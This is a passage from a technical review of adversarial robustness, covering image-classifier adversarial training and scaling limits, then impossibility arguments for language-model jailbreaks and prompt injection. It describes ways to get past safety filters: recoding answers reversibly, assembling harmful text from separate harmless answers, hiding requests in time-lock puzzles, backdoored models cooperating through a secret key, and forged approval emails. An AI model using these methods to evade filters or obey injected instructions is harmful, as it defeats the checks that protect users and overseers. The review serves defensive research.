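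Scores for standard adversarial training have been much more stable. RobustBench's figure for the network of Mądry and colleagues is still the 44.04% that AutoAttack found in 2020, although researchers routinely try new attacks on networks from their paper. In a public contest to attack their CIFAR-10 network, the three best attacks were within 0.07 points of each other. Developers of several later record-setting networks tested them with an additional attack, which lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points. Only four of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list have a lowest known score more than half a point below their AutoAttack score: the two MeanSparse networks, the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all.

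A weakness of this count is that many of the other networks may never have been tested with an attack designed for them. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, but doesn't say by how much. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that Wu and colleagues used for their record, can mask gradients at some settings.

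Even so, there is good reason to expect new attacks to reduce measured robustness less here than they did for earlier defences. Standard adversarial training adds nothing to the network that would interfere with an attack, and the network has already been trained against a strong one. An attack would have to lower the successive records by about 30 points to return them to the 2018 level, and no published attack has come close.

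### What robustness costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of undefended ones. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points. For about half the models, Bunzel found no published result for an undefended network of the same design and used a network of similar design instead. The fourth column leaves those models out.

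| Benchmark | Models | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against the same design only | Loss against the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

These averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, so they overstate how much clean accuracy the best recent ones lose. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.8% clean accuracy. A network of the same design, adversarially trained in 2023 with 20 million generated images, has 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% under attack. The loss of 2.4 points raises the error rate on ordinary images by nearly half, from 5.2% to 7.6%. The comparison may understate the loss somewhat, because the undefended network was trained without the generated images,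 which might have improved its accuracy too.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy seems avoidable. TRADES has a setting that controls how much weight training gives to robustness relative to clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues lowered it from 6 to 2, clean accuracy rose from 93.1% to 95.2%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 70.7% to 71.2%. Another method, MixedNUTS, combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 83.1%, eight points higher than the leading network's, and its accuracy under attack is 41.8%, less than one point lower.

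A robust network also takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one, according to an estimate cited by Wang and colleagues.

Croce and colleagues found other side effects. Robust networks tend to be underconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, against 4 for an ordinary network, although a simple rescaling of the scores removes most of the difference. Robust networks were also worse at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their classes. Their robustness varied widely between classes and, at 8/255, was especially low for deer. A developer who cares about a particular class therefore can't rely on the average score.

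### Changes absent from training

An attacker can use a different kind of change from the one a network was trained against. Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and also tested them with AutoAttack under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

| ImageNet network | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 budget of 2 | ℓ1 budget of 75 |
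|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, tested on larger pictures | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Billion-parameter transformer (Wang and colleagues) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

An ℓ1 limit of 75 lets an attacker change 75 values in a photograph from minimum to maximum. Changing every value in a 224×224 photograph by 4/255 gives a much larger ℓ1 total, about 2,360, but training on such slight, widespread changes gives much less protection against large changes to a few values. The networks still have some robustness to kinds of change they never trained on, and those with higher ℓ∞ scores generally have more of it.

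Part of the gain in the last two rows may come from larger pictures. Shafahi and colleagues showed that enlarging a picture without adding detail makes a fixed ℓ2 budget less powerful. Widening a picture from 224 to 320 pixels, as in the fourth row, makes an ℓ2 budget of 2 equivalent to 1.4 on the original picture, and an ℓ1 budget of 75 equivalent to about 37. With the larger pictures, the ConvNeXt-L network gained about 9 and 12 points on those two tests, but less than 2 points in ℓ∞, where enlargement does not shrink the budget. Wang and colleagues used 336-pixel pictures in the last stage of training their best network, so the same effect may have raised its ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores.

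Robust training can also help with accidental changes to images. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks tended to be considerably more accurate than ordinary ones on a version of CIFAR-10 with common image corruptions, especially if they were trained on ℓ2 changes. They also found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept more of that accuracy on similar pictures from other sources.

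Defended models do much worse when the attacker can choose among many kinds of change. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark on which Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. This kind of result depends heavily on the strongest setting tested, since a large enough change defeats any classifier, so it is weak evidence about small changes. It does show that a developer can infer little from a good score at 8/255 about how a model will perform against an attacker with more freedom.

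## Estimates of how far adversarial training can go, 2024 to 2026

The best adversarially trained networks still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial training with larger networks and more data will level off near 90% accuracy under attack, and that reaching that level would take almost a billion times as much computation as their own record-setting network. They also estimate that people get about 10% of the attacked images wrong, so part of the limit comes from the test itself.

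### A formula for loss under attack

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To fit one for adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven sets of images, whose quality ranged from an FID of 35.5 for the worst to 1.65 for the best. FID is a statistical distance between generated and real images, and is zero for a perfect imitation. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once.

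For a network with N parameters trained on D images, their main formula with its fitted values is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The term with N shrinks as the network grows, and the term with D shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term depends only on image quality, so it sets a floor that extra scale cannot remove. A second fit converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

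accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula on four of the image sets and tested it on two others, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26. Their graph shows a close match, but they don't give a figure for the error. Both test sets were lower quality than the best set used for fitting, so the test gives little evidence about whether the prediction for perfect images is accurate. When they included the set with an FID of 35.5, the formula fitted poorly and they needed a more complicated one.

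Their record network provides another check on the formula, because they trained it after fitting the formula. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. For images with an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 73.6%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack.

The formula also led to better use of computation. It showed that an earlier record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images scored 71.6%, about one point higher.

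### Extrapolating to the plateau

If N and D grow without limit, the loss approaches a floor. For the best generated images, that floor is 0.56, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy. For perfect images, it is 0.48, or about 90% accuracy.

Progress towards the floor is very slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 roughly 3,000 years. According to their formula, the most efficient way to use those operations is to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images, which would reach about 89% accuracy.

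The height of the plateau is much less certain than the close fit suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated with three methods and describe the conclusions as similar. For 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times what their record network used, and images of nearly the best quality, the methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, equivalent to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The lowest loss comes from a simple power law with no floor on the loss, while the other two formulas have a floor built in. The more complicated of these two has a higher floor for perfect images, which lowers the plateau from 90% to 87%.

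The conversion from loss to accuracy adds further doubt. It assumes a straight-line relationship, which gives an accuracy above 100% for any loss below 0.34. The true relationship must therefore depart from that line at some point, but nobody has trained a network with a loss low enough to show where.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had already found that extra computation brings small gains, in a separate study of 320 CIFAR-10 networks. In its fit, accuracy under AutoAttack grows with computation to the power 0.01, so ten times as much computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. At that rate, going from 74% to 90% would take about half a billion times as much computation, which is close to the estimate of Bartoldson and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, because exponents that round to 0.01 give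 estimates from under a million times to more than 10¹⁷ times as much computation.

### What people see in the attacked images

AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. To find out whether people would do better, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and OpenAI's GPT-4 label these attacked images. Each chose one of the ten classes and marked the answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

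On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If the people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

Some of the images were hard even before the attack. People were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Those difficult originals account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points that people lost, and the attack accounts for the rest.

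Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as invalid, meaning spoiled by the attack, unless two of the four labellers got it right or one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had created a convincing picture of something else, and most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

These invalid images are a fault of the benchmark. If an attack alters a picture of a horse until people see a dog, the benchmark still counts "dog" as an error because the original label was "horse". A network that classified images exactly as people do would therefore score about 90%, and a network could score 100% only by disagreeing with people on hundreds of images. Without the invalid images, the record network scores 79.5% and people score about 96.5%. Of the 26 points that the network lost on the full benchmark,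 about 7 came from invalid images and 19 from images that people could still recognise.

The corrected score of 79.5% is biased somewhat in the network's favour. The researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. The network under attack also affects which images become invalid. An ordinary network changes its answer after a faint pattern that people ignore, but a robust one may not change its answer until the picture starts to look like something else. Invalid images may therefore become more common as networks improve.

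This was a small study, and all three people were researchers on the project. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides some informal support. It describes a lecture where the audience saw two images attacked at 8/255 and, choosing from a short list of classes, gave the same wrong answers as the model. The 90% figure also does not measure people's own robustness, because the attacks targeted the network. An attacker who could search for changes that fool people might lower the figure.

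The study also weakens an earlier argument that the classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the perturbation budget of 8/255. But in the study, attacks within that budget altered about 280 of the 10,000 test images so that most participants saw a different class. For some images, then, the boundary people perceive between classes is much closer than the nearest differently labelled image in the dataset.

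### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason why robustness is hard to achieve. For each class, they consider the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They argue that for an ordinary network this set fills so much of the space of possible pictures that every picture is close to it, so an attacker only ever needs to make a small change.

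To sample the set, they start from random noise and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping at 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

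For samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, this method gives 3. The other method uses the distances between neighbouring samples to estimate how many numbers it takes to specify a position in the set. When the dimension is high, the estimate is only a lower bound.

| CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions) | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
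| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

To show how dimension could affect robustness, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared ℓ2 distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The squared difference between two random pictures averages 1/6 per dimension. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, all of that difference remains. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid extends towards the picture and closes some or all of the gap.

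With radii between 6 and 30, as in their simulation, R is about 19. The formula then gives a distance of about 23 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and about 3 for one that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. (Salvatore and colleagues quote a squared distance of about 50 for the second case, or a distance of about 7.) An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't cover even the shorter distance, because its changes have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. Dimension alone doesn't determine the distance, since a ball with a radius of 0.1 that extends in all 3,072 dimensions would be about as far away as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

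They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random pictures were farther from those sets. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that people could recognise as a horse, dog or deer, but most other samples looked like noise.

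These results are correlations. Adversarial training could both make a network more robust and shrink these sets, without the smaller sets causing the robustness. None of the networks was trained to reduce dimension, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so would help.

Part of the correlation also comes from the method of measurement. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and a tiny change to it is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat with high confidence. The resulting samples are still almost pure noise, so their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence on correctly classified test images is typically only 60% to 70%.

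A further problem with the comparison with people is that Salvatore and colleagues compare every picture a network accepts with real photographs, but people also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added. The set of pictures that people accept therefore extends at least slightly in every direction, as it must for any classifier that is robust to small changes. The experiments show that ordinary networks confidently classify pictures very close to random noise as objects, but they do not establish the title's claim that solving adversarial examples "requires" lower dimensions.

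Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distances to the decision boundary from real test images instead of from noise. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for up to 50 directions, at right angles to one another, in which a short move changes the network's answer. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so an attacker has many directions to choose from. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter.

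Robust networks can still classify images very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but the design guarantees that average because people had to choose one of the two answers. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

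### The ceilings compared

| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Measured concentration | at least 93.7% | The classifier knows the true label of every image outside a region covering 5.2% of them |
| Scaling formula, perfect images | about 90% | Unlimited scale, with the same training method and type of network |
| Scaling formula, best generated images | about 84% | The same, but with the image quality of 2024 |
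| People | about 90% | People correctly label every image that the record network gets right |
| Best network on RobustBench | 73.7% | No stronger attack exists |
| Vision transformer of Wu and colleagues | 75.0% | No stronger attack exists |

The 93.7% figure from Prescott and colleagues' half-space search is compatible with the lower ones. The search shows that the geometry of the images allows at least that much robustness, but not how to learn a classifier that robust. It also uses the true-label definition of an error, so an attack that really turns a horse into a dog does not count against the classifier. When Zhang and Evans required errors to fall on ambiguous images, their estimate for a classifier with about 8% clean error fell from 90% to about 82%, though a better search could raise the lower estimate.

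The scaling formula and the human study both give about 90%, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for a real limit. The match is suggestive, but their other formula gives 87%, and the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted. The formula also doesn't rule out better results from other methods, because a different training method or type of network could have a different limit.

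### What the remaining gap could be due to

The scaling formula gives a rough breakdown of the 26 points that the record network lost. The network's limited size accounts for about 4 points, the limited number of training images for 6, and their imperfect quality for another 6. The remaining 10 are the floor, about what people lost on the same benchmark.

By this estimate, data matters more than network size. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly found that training on generated images was among the best predictors of a network's robustness, along with the network's size and training loss. Better image generators would help, but a low FID is not enough, because a generator that only reproduced real CIFAR-10 images would have an FID near zero and add no new training data.

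More computation could recover some of the robust accuracy lost to limited model size and training data, but the amount needed would be impractical. Adversarial training with ten attack steps already takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training.

There is less evidence about architecture. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than architecture did, but they compared only two networks of the same general type. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer beat the record-holding WideResNet after training on fewer generated images, but the gain may be due more to its very long training than to its design.

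A better training method might make models more robust, but the scaling studies cannot show by how much, because they varied only the details of adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of computation spent when a model answers. It tested models that take both pictures and text, using attacks that altered a picture to make the model produce a chosen sentence. Telling the model to ignore any text in the picture made the attack much harder if the model had gone through extensive adversarial training, but did not protect an ordinary model. Extra reasoning also helped mainly models that were already robust, so it seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

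## Impossibility arguments for language models, 2023 to 2026

The theorems and measurements so far mostly concern small changes to pictures. A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot can write the whole prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to and no agreed budget ε. Prompts also consist of tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The harm comes from what the model writes or does rather than from a wrong label. Concentration of measure implies that most inputs are close to an error, but this matters little when an attacker can choose any input.

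From 2023, theorists developed new impossibility results for the two main kinds of attack on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied safety training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

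P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The probability P that the model assigns to a text is a weighted mix of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊, where α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and sentences drawn from P₋ have an average score of at most a negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ is typically at least e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

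The theorem is that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is now a small margin of error, and that this prompt needs no more than about

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. The proof follows from Bayes's rule. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are α/(1 − α) times P₋(s)/P₊(s), so every sentence typical of P₋ multiplies them by about e^β. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, five such sentences raise the odds to about 72 to 1. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences to the prompt. Generating 1,000 answers and returning the best one also adds only 1.4.

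For models of the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that α lies between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and β between 5 and 20. They could not isolate a real ill-behaved component, so they substituted a copy of the model trained to misbehave. In a test on Llama 2, where the bad behaviour was a disagreeable personality, their fit predicted a change after about three sentences, which is roughly when it occurred. They also found that β was about five times larger after safety training than before. If ln(1/α) grew by the same factor, an attacker would need a prompt about as long as before.

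The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the model is such a mixture. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and produces a harmful sentence at random, once in a million times. The behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely, because the model has no component that always behaves badly once it dominates. A model that can disregard part of its prompt, or recover after a bad sentence, may not fit the assumption either. Earlier text clearly influences what real models write next, but Wolf and colleagues leave open how closely these models resemble the mixture.

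The theorem also doesn't determine what share of the prompts people actually send would succeed. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might serve as a guardrail, but their formula gives a length sufficient for an attack, and shorter prompts may also work. A strict limit would also make a model much less useful. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, compares the amount of text that current models accept in one prompt to a full library shelf.

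Checking the model's answer before releasing it is a more promising way to avoid the theorem's limit, because the theorem covers only the model itself. Even the result about choosing the best of several answers assumes that the system must return one of them, so it does not apply to a system that refuses when all of them score badly.

### Judging answers by their meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no check on the meaning of a model's answers can be perfect. Its first argument concerns answers that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless all possible behaviours are permitted or none are.

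Given any program A, one can write a new program that runs A and then, if A finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when A finishes. A perfect judge of harm could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real computers. Even in theory, the theorem rules out only a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. A filter can block every program it cannot prove harmless, but it will also block some useful ones. The theorem gives no estimate of how many.

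Their second theorem applies to answers of limited length. Suppose the model can recode its answer in any reversible way a user requests, and the filter must block every recoding of an answer it would block. Suppose also that the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which recodings the user can reverse. Then the filter must permit either every possible answer or none. This is because, for any permitted answer, some reversible recoding turns a forbidden answer into it. The user might know that recoding, so the filter has to block the permitted answer as well.

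This requires the filter to block anything that might be a coded message. It would have to block even a weather report, since two people might have agreed on a secret meaning for "rain". In practice, a filter can also check the prompt for a request to recode the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover such filters. A filter could also block any answer it cannot interpret. Both measures will sometimes fail, but the theorem doesn't show how often.

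Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can collect harmless answers in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. In their most extreme case, a system with only two permitted answers still reveals one bit of information per answer, so a text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 answers. A filter that examines one answer at a time cannot rule this out, but a provider that monitors its users might notice it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with monitoring, access controls and, where the loss of usefulness is acceptable, a fixed list of approved outputs.

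Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objects that the results of Wolf and colleagues and of Glukhov and colleagues depend on strong assumptions. Vassilev offers a theorem that assumes only that AI systems work by computation. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that for any checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify.

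The unverifiable statement in the proof, however, is that every program that outputs a particular forbidden prompt exceeds a certain length. This statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. A checker that blocks every prompt cannot verify the statement either, yet it lets no forbidden prompt through. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow from the theorem.

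### Filters with less computing power than the model

Many developers screen prompts with a small, fast model before a large one reads them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this cannot protect every large model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A useful filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, so it lets nearly all of these harmful ones through too.

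The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of sequential steps, t, so extra computers do not help. One candidate puzzle is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time, where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. M′ looks for such puzzles and runs long enough to solve them, which a faster filter does not.

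The theorem shows that the filter almost always fails for this particular model and attacker, which is a stronger result than the existence of a single bad prompt. But it shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues admit that M′ may behave in a contrived way, but reply that attackers have exploited flaws in cryptography that at first seemed equally artificial. They also prove that even much stronger prompt filters fail if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret key, as a model with a deliberately planted back door might.

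Ordinary models may have a milder form of the problem. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that a filter limited to a few queries can miss something about a prompt that becomes clear only after longer reasoning.

Whether the theorem applies depends on how much less computing power the filter has than the model. In the version in lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model takes t steps and the filter gets only t^c, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and c is one half, the filter gets a million steps. This version does not cover a filter that always gets a tenth of the model's computing time, because t/10 exceeds t^c once t is large enough.

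A developer can also let the large model judge prompts itself, or give the filter access to the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues favour this approach and conclude that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. A full-strength filter would be expensive, and they add that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

Their theorem about filters on answers holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For every model M, there is a similar model M′ and a standard of harm by which the answers of M′ are harmful, although no efficient filter can tell them from the answers of M. The result depends on that standard of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that if anyone could compute the standard, it would itself be a filter.

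In the proof, recognising the harm takes exponentially longer than running the model. That might describe a complicated business plan whose effects nobody can foresee, but it poorly describes instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous because a person can read and follow them. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build wherever harm is easy to recognise.

A filter could also rewrite every prompt, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails as well if the message can survive the filter's edits, as a robust watermark would. They note that no fully provable watermark of this kind exists yet.

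### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

The theorem about wrappers in *The Defense Trilemma* needs no assumption about computing power. In its formal version, a wrapper D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x) before the model reads it. A continuous function f scores how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. If the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, then no continuous wrapper can leave every safe prompt unchanged and also achieve f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt x.

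A simple case shows the idea of the proof. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper D must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because D is continuous, it cannot jump at 0.5, so D(0.5) must equal 0.5, which is not below the threshold.

This is the smallest possible failure. A wrapper that leaves numbers up to 0.5 unchanged and lowers all larger ones to 0.5 is continuous, and it succeeds completely if the developer counts a score of exactly 0.5 as safe. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is harmless when behaviour at the threshold is benign, such as a polite refusal. The difficulty is more serious for some arrangements of safe and unsafe prompts. If the unsafe prompts form a hole in a flat sheet of safe ones, no continuous wrapper can move every unsafe prompt out of the hole and leave the surrounding prompts unchanged, even if the threshold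 counts as safe.

The paper also proves that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the score rises faster in some direction than the wrapper can lower it. To test this, the researchers scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses in 82 cells of a grid of prompt types, of which 66 were unsafe. They then simulated wrappers that moved prompts around the grid. For one smooth wrapper, the theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe. They did, along with 65 others, but this wrapper moved prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal risk, so it had little chance of helping.

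Wrappers that did not have to be continuous did much better. One that could move a prompt by up to five grid steps left three unsafe cells, and one that could move it by up to eight left none. The simulation illustrates how much the theorem depends on continuity, but it used known scores and rewrote no actual text, so it does not show that a real wrapper would do as well.

Real systems are unlikely to satisfy that assumption. A filter that passes one prompt and blocks a nearly identical one makes the kind of jump that the assumption rules out. Prompts are also discrete, so they do not form a connected space. The paper fills the gaps between observed prompts with a continuous function, but the failure that the theorem guarantees may then lie in a gap, where no actual prompt exists.

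For a finite set of prompts, the paper proves only that a wrapper which removes every failure and leaves safe prompts unchanged must map at least two different prompts to the same one. A wrapper can do this by replacing every harmful prompt with one fixed harmless prompt, with no loss to users whose prompts are safe. The system only has to log any attack before the replacement erases the evidence. The paper lists safety training, hard blocklists, output filters and human review among the defences its theorems do not cover.

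### Instructions hidden in data

An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as an email account, has to read text from strangers without obeying it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace the difficulty to the way models represent text. The developer's instructions and a stranger's email pass through the same network in the same format. Suppose someone sees a single internal representation, equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and has to guess which. Even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

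½ · (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When TV is 0.98, the error is 1%.

Some overlap is certain for single words, because both kinds of text contain words like "the". Pant and colleagues assume without proof that there is also overlap deeper in the network, where context changes each word's representation. They also argue that finite training cannot certify that a model treats infinitely many encodings of the same request alike. But the lack of a guarantee does not mean that an attack must succeed. Their theorem does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which an outside program decides which tools the model may use.

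Keeping instructions and data apart can make an agent less useful, since it often needs to act on what it reads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent cannot check the approval, a true claim and a forged one look the same, so it must pay both with the same probability. An agent that pays 90% of genuine claims also pays 90% of equally convincing forgeries, and it can lower that share only by refusing more genuine claims.

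A human assistant with no way to check would face the same choice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not establish that such indistinguishable pairs always exist. In this example, a digital signature or a question to the head of department would tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect claims that an agent can't verify to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because each means of verification covers only some of the situations an attacker can invent.

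*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a positive result about information leaks, which it calls the fence theorem. As soon as the agent reads untrusted material, the system permanently withdraws every tool that injected text could trigger. The agent then meets the paper's definition of security even if the model obeys the injected instructions, provided that each injection triggers only a single tool call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. In the refund example, the same rule would set p to zero, but only because the agent could no longer pay any claim that arrived by email, whether forged or genuine.

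## Defended systems in use, 2022 to 2026

The impossibility theorems for language models do not determine how often a real defence fails. Developers defend against jailbreaks mainly by training the model itself to withstand attacks and by adding classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. Both defences greatly reduce the success of known attacks, but they also cause some harmless requests to be refused. People who persistently attack a particular system still find weaknesses, as they do in the best Go programs.

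### Adversarial training for language models

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training, and attacks on text are slow to compute. An attacker can change a prompt only by whole tokens, so has to try many substitutions. R2D2, an early method of adversarial training against text attacks, needs about 2,570 passes through the model to compute one adversarial example.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) cut this to 20 in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. They attacked these numbers directly, in ten gradient steps, and capped the change to each embedding at between 5% and 10% of a typical embedding's length. The altered numbers need not correspond to any real text. They then trained the model to make a refusal more likely under attack and the harmful answer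 less likely. The whole process took at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

Robustness to these artificial changes carried over to attacks with real text. In one attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. It succeeded on 40% of requests against a model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against a similar model trained with the new method. A version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model withstood all three main attacks, but the test used only 40 harmful requests, so a true failure rate of up to about 7% is consistent with this result. Repeating the training without attacks did not improve robustness.

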